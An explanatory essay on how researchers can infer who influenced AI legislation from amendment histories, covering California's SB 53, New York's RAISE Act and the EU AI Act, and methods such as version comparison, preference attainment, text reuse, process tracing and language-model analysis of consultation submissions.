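# What the amendment histories of AI bills show about who influenced them

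## How AI bills change between first draft and law, and what records survive

A bill's amendment history consists of its dated texts, from introduction to enactment, and the official papers that record the changes. Laws on artificial intelligence often have long amendment histories. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models (in US bills, AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power or money), at one stage carried a maximum fine of $10 million, but the law as passed has a maximum of $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a report that committee staff wrote in the last days before passage, lists the cut among thirteen changes that narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns". Two industry groups opposed the bill at that point and three more opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Any of them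 could have sought the lower fine, but the report does not identify who asked for it.

California, New York and the European Union differ in who can change a bill, when they can change it, and what records they leave, so any account of who influenced a bill has to start with procedure.

### California

Any member of the California Senate or Assembly can introduce a bill. That member, called the bill's author, stays in charge of it to the end. (A "sponsor" in California is an outside group that promotes the bill; SB 53 had three.) The bill goes through one or more policy committees, then the appropriations committee if it costs money, then a vote of the whole house. The second house repeats these steps. If it changes the text, the first house has to agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor.

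The text can change at nearly all of these steps. The bill's author submits author's amendments before a committee hearing, often after private talks with supporters and opponents. A committee adopts committee amendments when it passes the bill, and floor amendments come later, when the bill is before the whole house. The dated history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows seven amended versions of SB 53 between February and September 2025, with two from author's amendments, four from committee votes and one from the Assembly floor.

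These labels do not reliably show who wanted a change. A bill's author may offer an amendment because a committee chair privately required it in exchange for a hearing, and a committee may adopt an amendment that the author requested.

The suspense file is the hardest step for outsiders to follow. The appropriations committees hold costly bills on this list, then pass, amend or stop them without public debate. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* generally place a bill on the list if it would cost $150,000 or more in any year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* set the threshold at $50,000 for the state's general fund or private funds and $150,000 for special funds. A bill that gives a state agency substantial work will usually meet these thresholds. The state Department of Justice, for example, estimated its own costs under SB 53 at about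 $1.1 million for the first year.

Witnesses can testify when the bill first comes before the committee, though according to the California Globe, authors have almost never presented such bills over the last two decades. The bill then waits until shortly before the deadline for money bills, when the committee takes up the whole list "for vote only", meaning it hears no testimony and the author need not attend.

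On August 29, 2025, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Buffy Wicks, read out the results for 261 Senate bills and sent 190 of them to the floor, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). The equivalent hearing in August 2026 covered 293 bills (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2026). Wicks described each amendment in a phrase or two, and the same phrases appear in the committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025). SB 7, a bill on automated decisions by employers, passed with amendments to "strike the appeal process, narrow employer obligations" and exempt collective bargaining agreements, "among other changes". For SB 69, on an AI program at the state Department of Justice, the result was given only as "Hold in committee". Wicks said the wording of most amendments would be available the following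 Tuesday or later, so for several days the public knew that SB 7 had changed but could not read the new text.

The list separates bills passed "with author's amendments" from bills passed "as amended". One utility bill, SB 24, had both kinds of amendment, each on a different subject. This suggests the committee tracks the difference, so readers can use the labels, subject to the caution above about how much they show. The committee's rules limit its regular hearings to a bill's fiscal effect. But an exemption for collective bargaining agreements looks more like labor policy than a way to save money, and the published list doesn't explain how it got into the bill.

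After the suspense file, the author can still amend the bill on the floor. California's constitution requires the final text to be in print and online for 72 hours before the last vote. SB 53's floor amendments of September 5 sent the bill back to the privacy committee for one more hearing, for which staff wrote the report with the thirteen changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill but cannot rewrite it. Any wording the governor's office wants must therefore be added before final passage, and in the record it will look like any other amendment.

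A bill's dated versions survive better than any other record. The legislature publishes every one, with additions and deletions marked against the previous version. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) gathers that bill's successive texts on a single page. Commercial tools also compare versions, as LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2655 Compare Versions* (2024) does for a bill on election deepfakes that the Senate alone amended four times between June and August 2024. These texts show what changed and when, but not the reasons for the changes.

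The reasons for amendments appear in the committee analysis, a report by a committee's staff that explains recent amendments and lists supporters and opponents. It is the most useful document in the California record, but it needs checking. The privacy committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53, because the latest amendments were printed only late the week before. An earlier analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), says the September 2 version has a revenue threshold of $500 million, then quotes a letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that attacks a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The letter evidently addressed an older text. The same analysis calls the bill's fine "unspecified", which is hard to reconcile with the later report that it was cut from $10 million. When two analyses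 disagree like this, a researcher has to rely on the text of the version itself.

Hearings add a little to the record of how a bill changed. CalMatters published a transcript in which SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, went through the late changes, including the penalty of $1 million per violation.

### New York

New York legislators amend their bills by printing a new text under the same number with a letter added, A for the first revision and B for the next. In each print, underscoring marks language the bill would add to existing law, and brackets mark language it would delete. These marks don't show what changed since the previous print, so readers have to compare the two prints themselves.

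The more important difference comes after passage, when a bill can wait until the end of the year for the governor's decision and the governor can use that time to bargain over its content. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the governor negotiates changes with the bill's sponsor (in New York, the legislator who carries it) and legislative leaders. The governor signs the original bill in return for the changes, and the leaders introduce a second bill, the chapter amendment, to write them into the new law. The changes may be technical or may gut the measure. The RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, and lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment in early January 2026.

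For a time, then, two texts exist, and anyone who reads the signed bill sees terms the parties have already agreed to replace.

Influence is easier to study here than in California in one respect. The chapter amendment is a separate document, so comparing it with the bill as passed isolates the changes that came out of bargaining with the governor. In California, those changes would be mixed in with others from months of committee work. But the bargaining is private, and drafts exchanged between June and December rarely become public. The comparison also doesn't show where the governor's demands came from, since companies and advocacy groups lobby governors too.

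Some of that lobbying leaves a written record. When a bill reaches the governor, the governor's lawyers collect letters about it from agencies, companies and advocacy groups in a file called the bill jacket, which the state later opens to the public. The governor may also issue a short memorandum on signing that mentions an agreement on amendments. The jacket contains only what people chose to put in writing at this last stage, so it leaves out phone calls and meetings.

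### The European Union

EU laws start with the European Commission, the EU's executive. It proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The Commission publishes its proposal, invites comments, and posts the replies online under the senders' names. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the directly elected European Parliament then work on the proposal separately.

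In the Council, national officials go through the text article by article behind closed doors. The government holding the Council's six-month presidency writes compromise texts, which are drafts that try to reconcile the member states, and circulates new ones as talks continue. Once ministers can agree, they adopt a "general approach", the Council's negotiating position, as they did for the AI Act in December 2022. The Council publishes the general approach but restricts the circulation of many of the earlier drafts. Anyone may request these, but the Council may refuse or redact them. Drafts often leak before they are officially released. A compromise text carries the presidency's name, so a reader who sees a new exemption in it usually cannot tell which government asked for it.

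Parliament works more openly, at least in the middle of its process. One member, the rapporteur, leads work on the bill and publishes a draft report. Other members then table amendments, and Parliament prints each one with the old wording beside the new and the names of the members who signed it. No other stage in these three systems so regularly links names to particular words. The political groups then meet in private to merge the amendments into compromise amendments. The committee votes on these, and the whole Parliament adopts a position, as it did on the AI Act in June 2023. The merging makes wording harder to trace, because a phrase in the adopted position may come from one signed amendment, from several, or from the closed meetings.

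The two bodies then have to agree on a text, which they do mostly in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The working document is a table with four columns. The first three set out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position line by line, and negotiators fill in the fourth with the compromise as they go. The finished table shows, for every line, whether the outcome follows one institution's wording or is new. It doesn't record the reasons for the outcome. An institution may have conceded on one article in exchange for a gain on another fifty pages away.

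The EU institutions do not routinely publish the four-column table while talks are under way. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled, in *De Capitani v Parliament*, that Parliament had wrongly refused a citizen access to the fourth column of two such tables, and that no general presumption of secrecy covers them. Negotiations still move faster than access requests. In January 2024 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published a leaked table with the AI Act's nearly final text, before the institutions had released it. Such leaks are often the best evidence for the last weeks of a negotiation, but each shows a single moment chosen by the leaker, and readers may not know how many drafts came before or after.

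### Position letters and lobbying reports

Bill versions and tables record what changed. The best source for who wanted a change is the position letter, in which a company or group tells legislators what it thinks of a bill. These letters are useful when a group declares itself "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended," because they state the changes its position depends on, and a reader can check those changes against the next version.

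California's legislature collects these letters through an online portal open to lawmakers and their staff but not to the public. Staff release letters for individual bills on request. CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* (2026) reports that the news organization asked the Assembly in bulk for letters from January 1 to February 10, 2026, and received them in May. By then, many of the bills they addressed had died, moved to the other house or changed heavily, and two bills to put the letters online had received no Assembly hearing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee when it reported on SB 53, wrote one of those two bills. Common Cause, which is pressing for the change, counts at least ten state legislatures that already post such letters. In California the public otherwise depends on excerpts in committee analyses, or on a company's decision to publish its own letter.

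Lobbying reports mostly don't fill the gap. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) includes a filled-in sample of the quarterly report that California lobbying firms must file. The fictional firm received $9,000 from one client to lobby on AB 12, AB 58 and AB 268, and $10,000 from another to lobby on AB 268 and SB 243. The form does not show whether the two clients were on the same side of AB 268, which clause either of them wanted to change, or how much of the money went to that bill. The reports also come late. Those for July to September are due on October 31, about a month after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29.

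California reuses bill numbers every session and lobbying filings do not state the session, so a search for one bill may turn up lobbying on an older one, as the California Target Book warns its users. Filers occasionally volunteer more detail. In a report from early 2021, for example, a waste authority in Alameda County noted its "support" for one request to a state agency.

New York's records have the same gap. The state's public database shows which bills a lobbyist worked on, but lobbyists do not have to disclose what position they took, as Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026) points out. A pending bill, which had reached an Assembly committee by the end of May 2026, would make them choose among categories that include support "with proposed amendments", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. In Colorado, according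 to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), lobbyists' clients already report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill, and Montana's reports have a category for "modification". Such categories would show that a company wanted a bill changed, but not what change it wanted.

In the EU, organizations that lobby the institutions list the legislation they track and their yearly spending in a public Transparency Register, and members of Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists. Neither source shows what position an organization took on a particular article of a bill.

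### Who writes the words

Every version of a California bill has its author's name at the top, and the appropriations rules require the author to sign the original of any author's amendment. The signature shows who took responsibility for the text, but the author's staff, a committee consultant, a state agency, a sponsor or a company's lawyer may have written it. The text then goes through the Office of the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers, and both houses accept only bills and amendments in that office's format. According to the California Globe, the office's attorneys do the formal drafting even when someone else has written a first version, and they may change the language to fit the rest of the state's code. These changes can remove the phrases a reader might use to match a clause to a lobbyist's letter.

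Lobbyists' drafts are an ordinary part of writing bills. The *Micheli Files*, Capitol Weekly's column on legislative practice, advises legislative staff to give the drafting attorney any materials a lobbyist has supplied, but not to hand the job over to the lobbyist, who represents a client. The column adds that whatever staff tell the attorney is confidential.

Section 10207 of California's Government Code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), gives legislators an attorney-client relationship with the Legislative Counsel and keeps proposed bills and amendments out of the public record unless the legislature's own rules provide otherwise. The legislature has read this protection broadly. For KQED's *Details Fuzzy on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups*, a reporter asked how many "unbacked" bills (drafts that no legislator had yet put a name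 to) the Legislative Counsel's office had prepared in the 2013–14 session, and how many each member had requested. The legislature's lawyers refused, saying that even these totals were exempt from disclosure.

The Council of the EU once released member states' proposed amendments to a draft regulation with the governments' names removed. Access Info Europe, a transparency group, sued, and in 2013 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ruling that the Council had not justified withholding the names. In the European Parliament, the names of members who sign amendments are public from the start, but the members do not have to declare whether a company or campaign group supplied the wording. Since 2023 rapporteurs have had to attach to their reports a list of the outside organizations that gave them input. This list does not link organizations to particular amendments.

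## How to test whether a change in the text shows influence

Official documents rarely show who asked for a change in a bill, so researchers usually have to infer it. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008), a review of methods, uses the political scientist Jack Nagel's definition of influence as a causal relation between what someone wants from a decision and how the decision turns out. By this definition, a company influenced a bill only if the bill would have come out differently had the company wanted something else. A company can therefore get everything it asked for without having any influence, if legislators would have done the same thing anyway.

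### Comparing two versions

The researcher first matches each provision in one version of a bill with its counterpart in the next version. The matching goes by content rather than section number, because one new section near the top renumbers everything below it. Software often reports a moved paragraph as one deletion and one insertion, so someone has to read the results. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss anything legislators added and later removed, which may be the provisions they bargained over.

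Next, the researcher sets aside changes with no legal effect, such as new numbering, corrected cross-references and tidier grammar. One way to identify them is to check whether the new wording would give any person or company a different duty, right or penalty. Even a small edit can do this. Replacing "shall" with "may" turns a duty into a choice, and a new definition of "developer" changes the meaning of every clause that uses the word, even though the wording of those clauses stays the same.

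The researcher then codes each remaining change as weakening the bill, strengthening it or neutral, and notes for whom. In SB 7, the California bill on automated decisions by employers, the amendment that struck the appeal process weakened the bill for workers who might want to contest a decision. The exemption for collective bargaining agreements is harder to code, since it frees some employers from the bill's rules, but unions may prefer to negotiate their own. A change that weakens the bill for one group and strengthens it for another should get two codes rather than an average. Ideally, two people code separately, before reading any lobbying letters, because a coder who knows that a company asked for a change is more likely to see it as a concession.

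After coding, the researcher lists everyone who asked for each change, with the date of each request. A request counts only if it came before legislators settled the change, which may happen some days before the new text appears. For example, the Assembly Appropriations Committee announced its amendments to SB 7 before the public could read them.

The list also has to include requests that legislators refused. A company that made forty requests and won four looks powerful if the researcher reports only the four. Researchers can include the refusals when a company's full list of requests is public, as it is in the AI company Anthropic's letter about California's SB 1047.

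For each change, the researcher should then list rival explanations, meaning causes other than the suspected lobbying that would have produced the same change. Another group may have asked for the same thing. The appropriations committee may have wanted a cheaper bill, lawyers may have warned that a court would strike the clause down, or the governor's staff may have threatened a veto. The bill's author may have traded the clause for a vote, or simply reconsidered. The researcher should write down what evidence each explanation would leave. If legislators cut a clause to save money, for example, an earlier fiscal estimate should show that the clause would cost the state money.

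Rival explanations can also be true together. For example, a veto threat and company lobbying can both explain an amendment. If the company had lobbied the governor, the threat was one of the steps by which the company got its way. Collier recommends Sherry Zaks's work on such explanations in a 2019 addendum to his guide, *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011).

The last step is to grade the evidence for each change, and three grades are enough for most bills:

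- **Weak:** the change went in a direction the group favored.
- **Moderate:** the change matches a specific request that the group made beforehand and that few others made.
- **Strong:** in addition, something connects the request to the drafting (distinctive wording, an internal email, an admission by an official), and the main rival explanations fit the facts badly.

Each grade applies to a single change, since there may be strong evidence that a company got one clause rewritten and no evidence that it affected the next.

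### Preference attainment

Preference attainment measures how close the final text comes to what a group asked for, whatever the cause. The researcher places each version of the bill on a scale with the group's preferred outcome, called its ideal point, and checks whether the bill moved closer to that point.

Suppose a scale of strictness runs from 0, for a bill that requires nothing, to 10. A bill starts at 9 and ends at 6. A company wanted 3, and a trade association wanted 2. If *x₀* is the bill's starting position, *x₁* its final position and *p* a group's ideal point, the group's gain is

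|*x₀* − *p*| − |*x₁* − *p*|

The bill moved three points closer to the company's goal (6 − 3 = 3) and three points closer to the association's (7 − 4 = 3). But it moved only three points in total, so they cannot each have caused the whole move. Either group may have caused all of it, or they may have shared it in any proportion. It is also possible that neither mattered and the governor's office insisted on a 6 for its own reasons. All of these explanations fit the same numbers. The company ended up closer to its goal than the association did (3 points away, against 4), but only because it asked for less, so the final distances don't settle the question either.

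A consumer group that wanted 10 could have influenced the bill even though its distance from the bill grew from 1 to 4. If the bill would have fallen to 3 without the group's campaign, the campaign kept it three points closer to the group's position, as much as either opponent gained. Political scientists call this kind of defensive campaign counteractive lobbying, and Dür lists it among the main obstacles to measuring influence.

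The formula also relies on groups being honest about what they want. If the company asked for a 3 only to leave room for bargaining and would have been content with a 6, the formula shows it getting half of what it wanted when it actually got everything. Dür warns that interviews don't reliably fix this, because people may misstate their preferences even after the decision is over.

A single scale also treats all provisions as equally important. In Dür's example, a group that wins on 20% of the issues looks weak, but it may have won on every issue it cared about. Splitting the bill into many small issues helps, but researchers then have to find out what each group wanted on each one.

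One refinement, by Piet Verschuren and Bas Arts, compares groups in pairs and scores which group's position was closer to the outcome, then leaves out successes that had some other cause. The number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a bill with 20 active groups needs 190 comparisons. The method also penalizes extreme positions. In their own test, on the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored well below the EU and Japan. Dür suggests that this may be because the method doesn't measure how far a country pulled the result toward its own position.

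One large advantage of preference attainment is that it can pick up the effects of secret lobbying, since a group's influence should appear in the outcome however the group exerted it. Researchers can also apply the measure to many decisions at once and hope that errors in single cases cancel out. Dür describes a large American project that took 98 issues from a random sample of lobbyists. It found that a group's money was a weak predictor of success, and that business did only slightly better than other interests.

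Researchers who had already applied this approach to the EU mostly used interviews to find out what groups wanted. Heike Klüver had software estimate it from the groups' documents instead, which made much larger studies possible. Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed comparing the positions in groups' documents with the final policy to identify winners and losers. One program for this purpose, Wordfish, places documents on a scale using only how often each word appears. It models the expected count of word *j* in document *i* as

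exp(*αᵢ* + *ψⱼ* + *βⱼθᵢ*)

Here *αᵢ* adjusts for the length of the document and *ψⱼ* for how common the word is. *βⱼ* measures how sharply the word divides the documents, and *θᵢ* is the document's position, which the researcher wants to estimate.

Klüver (2011), in *The contextual nature of lobbying*, used text analysis on submissions to European Commission consultations, covering 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues. A group's lobbying success depended on the relative size of its coalition and on how prominent the issue was. The traits of individual groups had no systematic effect. If this is right, a change that a researcher credits to one company may often be the work of a coalition.

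Researchers disagree about how well these programs analyze lobbying papers. In *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) compared computer estimates with careful hand coding of the submissions to one consultation, on carbon dioxide emissions from cars. The two methods agreed only to a limited extent and led to different conclusions about how successful the groups had been. Klüver (2015) answered each criticism and concluded that none prevents scholars from using the technique.

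Even if Klüver is right about large samples, word counts work poorly for studying a single bill, because "developers shall report" and "developers shall not have to report" contain nearly the same words. Counts are better at detecting a broad drift in vocabulary. *Quantitative Text Analysis*, a study of how such methods apply to EU policymaking, mentions a finding that the language of EU tobacco legislation moved away from that of public health groups' submissions and toward the industry's.

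### Text reuse

Text reuse is matching wording in two documents, which suggests that someone copied one from the other or both from a third. It is more specific evidence than preference attainment, because many groups may want a weaker bill but few will independently write the same forty words.

The best-known use of the method was on the EU's data protection regulation. In early 2013, while the European Parliament was working on the bill, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed that some members' amendments closely resembled lobbying papers. According to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*, he identified the sources as Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation. The website LobbyPlag then published lobbyists' requests side by side with committee amendments, and Corporate Europe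 Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reported dozens of word-for-word copies. The Daily Dot reported 64 instances of identical text. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing based on the site, gives the share of amendments with lobby content as 25.45% for the British member Malcolm Harbour, 23.64% for Sajjad Karim and 22.73% for Giles Chichester.

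These figures are good evidence about where the members got their wording. They are weaker evidence about the law, because an amendment tabled in committee is only a proposal. The American Chamber of Commerce, for instance, wanted lower fines. The Commission had proposed a maximum of 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the regulation that passed in 2016 allows 4%.

The comparison could also include only documents that someone had obtained, and the chamber's memo came from a digital rights group. According to The Independent, rivals complained that the members leading the privacy campaign had copied suggestions too. Eva Lichtenberger, a critic of the corporate amendments, replied that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and nongovernmental organizations far fewer. Her point about the balance of lobbying is fair, but it also means that industry text had many more chances to produce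 a match.

Amy McKay's research on the Affordable Care Act, the US health care law of 2010, deals with part of this problem by starting from a complete set of requests. McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, used written comments that nearly 900 interest groups sent to the Senate Finance Committee in 2009, and linked the requests to legislation. An earlier article, *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018), had used plagiarism software to find similar and sometimes identical language in lobby groups' letters and senators' amendments. University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* gives the main numbers from McKay's later book, which covers 866 groups and 564 committee amendments:

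| Outcome | Groups that gave to committee senators | Groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of preferences met in the chairman's draft | about 41% | 22% |
| Share of requests met in the committee's report | 43% | 26% |
| Predicted chance that a senator offered an amendment the group wanted | 26% | 7% |

When a group or its lobbyist hosted a fundraiser for a senator, the odds that the senator offered legislation the group had requested were at least three and a half times as high.

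Because McKay counted failed requests along with successful ones, these numbers are stronger evidence of influence than a list of copied passages. They still do not prove that the money caused the amendments, since groups may give to senators who already agree with them. McKay partly addresses this problem by finding that contributions made more difference where legislators had no strong preference of their own. However, most of the amendments never got into the bill.

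This may explain why McKay found a sizable effect of money, while the 98-issue project found a weak one and Klüver found no effect of individual groups' traits. McKay argues that contributions matter most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. An obscure committee amendment fits that description much better than the outcome of a major policy dispute does.

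A recent EU case shows text reuse near its strongest as evidence of influence. A 2023 directive on energy efficiency required data centers to report their energy and water use, and the Commission drew up detailed rules to carry it out. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces how those rules changed. The first draft, from December 2023, provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope each proposed the same new article. The final text, in March, contained that article almost word for word. It obliges the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares the texts side by side and finds a second match in one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

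The Commission only partly disputes the charge. A spokeswoman rejected "the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting," according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). But she said that the Commission had changed the wording "by using parts of the proposals submitted by stakeholders," while keeping its original intention of protecting business secrets. In May 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to delete the clause.

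The dates, the matching text and the spokeswoman's statement leave little doubt about where the words came from, but only part of the policy was new. The December draft already kept figures for single sites out of the Commission's publications, so the companies can't take credit for that. The new article also bound national governments and classed all the figures as commercially sensitive, which makes them much harder to obtain through a freedom of information request. DigitalEurope had raised this concern in its submission, citing access requests from "competitors and NGOs". The evidence that lobbying produced this extension is strong, but it doesn't show how much influence Microsoft and DigitalEurope each had, because they sent in the same text.

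Searching for reused text can produce false positives and miss real influence. A short match is weak evidence because lawyers everywhere use stock phrases. Lobbyists also quote drafts back to legislators, so it is essential to check the dates to see which text came first. Two texts may also share a source unrelated to lobbying, as when New York rewrote its RAISE Act with text from California. The method misses requests that a legislature's lawyers have put into their own words. It also misses most deletions, because a company that gets a clause removed leaves no words to match, and it is of little use when only a number changes.

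### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence we would expect under that claim and under each rival explanation. Collier sorts the tests into four kinds, according to whether failing the test rules out the claim and whether passing it confirms the claim. The examples below concern a claim that a company's lobbying led to a particular amendment.

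| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | The company met the bill's author that month |
| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim fails | The company made its request before legislators settled the change |
| Smoking gun | The claim stands | Some doubt | A staff email sends the company's text to the drafting attorney as the amendment |
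| Doubly decisive | The claim stands and its rivals fail | The claim fails | A complete drafting file gives the reason for the change |

A claim must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but many false claims pass too, so the test is mainly useful for ruling claims out. Finding a smoking gun strongly supports a claim, but failing to find one proves little, because few lobbying campaigns leave an email like the one in the table. Doubly decisive evidence is rare, and California's law keeping drafting files confidential makes it even rarer there.

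Collier cautions against applying the categories rigidly, because the same evidence can belong in different rows depending on what else the researcher knows. For example, matching text is a straw in the wind if the shared passage is a stock definition, but it is close to a smoking gun if the passage is long and unusual and the company's letter is the only earlier document that contains it.

A common mistake is to treat passing several hoop tests as proof of influence. Dür describes Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, and its part in the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that set out to create a single market. Cowles relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the overlap in time between its campaign and the renewed push for integration. All of this would more or less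 have to be true if the Round Table was influential, but it could also be true if governments had already decided to create a single market and welcomed business support.

When process tracing errs, it usually finds too little influence. Each step from request to amendment needs evidence, so if one step took place in a private meeting, a strict researcher may conclude that there was no influence. Interviews can supply the missing evidence, but politicians and lobbyists both have reasons to slant their accounts, and memories fade.

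Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. In one study that Dür cites, an oil shipping group strongly opposed an EU compensation fund for pollution damage and prevented it. The study's author still judged the group not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees because the group got what it wanted.

Dür advises combining methods, because process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it. This is sensible, but combining methods takes more time per case, and the advice doesn't cover what to do when they give different results.

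### How much a match proves

Andrew Bennett, whose version of the four tests Collier adapted, notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that they draw informally on Bayesian logic. This is a rule for changing one's confidence in a claim when new evidence comes in. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

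Suppose a researcher is testing the claim that one company's lobbying caused a bill to gain an exemption for small firms. Before comparing the texts, the researcher gives this a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The researcher then finds that the new version contains the exemption the company requested. If the claim is true, the chance of finding this is high, say 90%.

The chance of seeing the same exemption if the claim is false matters most. If nobody else asked for the exemption and the idea is unusual, that chance might be 5%. If the claim is true, the chance is 90%, so the evidence is 90 ÷ 5 = 18 times as likely as it would be if the claim were false. The odds then rise from 1:4 to 18:4, and the researcher's confidence rises from 20% to about 82%.

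But suppose the text and the company's letter were the same, and nine other groups had asked for the same exemption. Legislators might well have added it without hearing from this company, so the chance of seeing the match if the claim is false might be 60%. The match is then only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. The odds rise to 1.5 to 4 and confidence from 20% to about 27%, though the same match was nearly convincing in the first case.

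Even 27% may be too high. If nothing set the company apart from the other nine, the researcher's initial confidence should have been below 10%. If it was 8%, the match raises it to about 12%.

The numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows them exactly, but the calculation is still useful because the researcher has to consider how likely the match would have been without the company. When ten groups ask for the same exemption, it is hard to credit any one of them, so a better question is whether they had an effect together. The exemption may be good evidence that they did, provided legislators were unlikely to add it without pressure. The evidence can often support the claim that industry lobbying weakened a clause even when it can't show that a particular company did.

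Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but only if it is independent. Two news articles that rely on the same anonymous official should count as one piece of evidence.

### Tracing requests with language models

Checking who else asked for a change means reading every submission, and a popular consultation can draw thousands. Researchers have used software to analyze submissions for years. One team ran topic analysis and duplicate detection on nearly three million comments on US federal rules. Another grouped 830 responses to EU consultations, including the one on the AI Act, by subject. These methods give an overview of the debate, but they don't identify the sentence where a particular company made a request.

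Language models can get closer to this. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the consultation on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. The system turned PDF attachments into text, split the text into paragraphs and removed unreadable ones. It then instructed a small language model, gpt-5-nano, to name the topics in each paragraph and copy at least one exact quote for each topic. It produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotes from 4,322 submissions. When the researchers searched for the quotes in the original paragraphs, 99.1% matched and a little under 200 did not.

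The quotes are the most useful part for a study of influence because a reader can trace any result back to the sentence behind it. A genuine quote can still be mislabeled, and the team left a systematic check of the labels for later work.

The system also has trouble with the documents that matter most here, lobbyists' proposed amendments, which often come as a table with the current text in one column and the lobbyist's text in the other. Bertaglia and colleagues report that their paragraph filter does badly on tables and itemized recommendations, and that text conversion can fail by reading across two columns instead of down each one. A stronger language model would not solve this, because the lost text would not be in its input.

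The system identifies topics but does not test influence. To test influence, a researcher would have to extract what each group wanted changed, link it to a clause in the next draft, and track dates and refused requests. Language models could do much of this work and make it practical to count how many groups asked for the same thing, a number the calculation above depends on. They can only read what groups submitted, so they would miss private meetings.

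### Influence that leaves no change in the text

All of these methods start from a change in a document, so they miss influence that produces no such change. A group that shapes a bill before it is published has no reason to ask for amendments. Dür imagines a researcher who sees an EU proposal pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect, when they had already won everything they wanted while the Commission was writing it.

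Lawmakers also form their ideas about a subject before they write bills. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 people (*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, 2026). Most of the participants represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that they used accounts of AI's past and future to make some kinds of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even anti-American. The hearings are evidence of who had the chance to persuade senators, but it is very hard to test whether any later bill would have been different with other witnesses.

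A legislator may also leave a clause out of a bill because they expect a powerful company to object, so the company never has to ask for its removal. Dür's example is EU farm policy, where the Commission is likely to consider how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform. Under Nagel's definition this is influence, since the lobbies' preferences affected the outcome. But a researcher who looks for letters and meetings will find few, and may conclude that the lobbies are weak.

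At the extreme, influence keeps a bill from being introduced. In a 1962 article, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has two faces, winning decisions and keeping issues off the agenda so that no decision is made. Their argument is a serious problem for amendment histories, which exist only for introduced bills. It also applies to bills that stop early, such as SB 69, which the Assembly Appropriations Committee held.

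Researchers can sometimes study influence on blocked bills through campaign contributions. In *Vote buying and negative agenda control*, Van Parys (2026) studied the Build Back Better Act, a large US spending bill that never reached the Senate floor in 2021. Two Democratic senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, held the deciding votes. Van Parys used data on other legislators to estimate what each senator would have received in campaign contributions without the bill. Sinema received significantly more than the estimate and Manchin did not. This suggests that groups do spend money to stop bills before a vote, and that studies of recorded votes therefore understate the influence of money. It does not prove that the money changed Sinema's position, and the mixed result is a reason for caution.

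People's statements about their own influence are of limited help. A lobby group may exaggerate its success to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organize against it. Dür describes work on EU trade policy in which nongovernmental organizations and business lobbyists each complained of having little influence compared with the other. Officials like to say that they made up their own minds. A statement deserves more weight when it is awkward for the person making it. In the data center case, campaigners had an interest in saying that the Commission copied from Microsoft, so the Commission's acknowledgment that it used stakeholders' text is better evidence.

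## California's SB 1047: checking one company's requests against the amended bill

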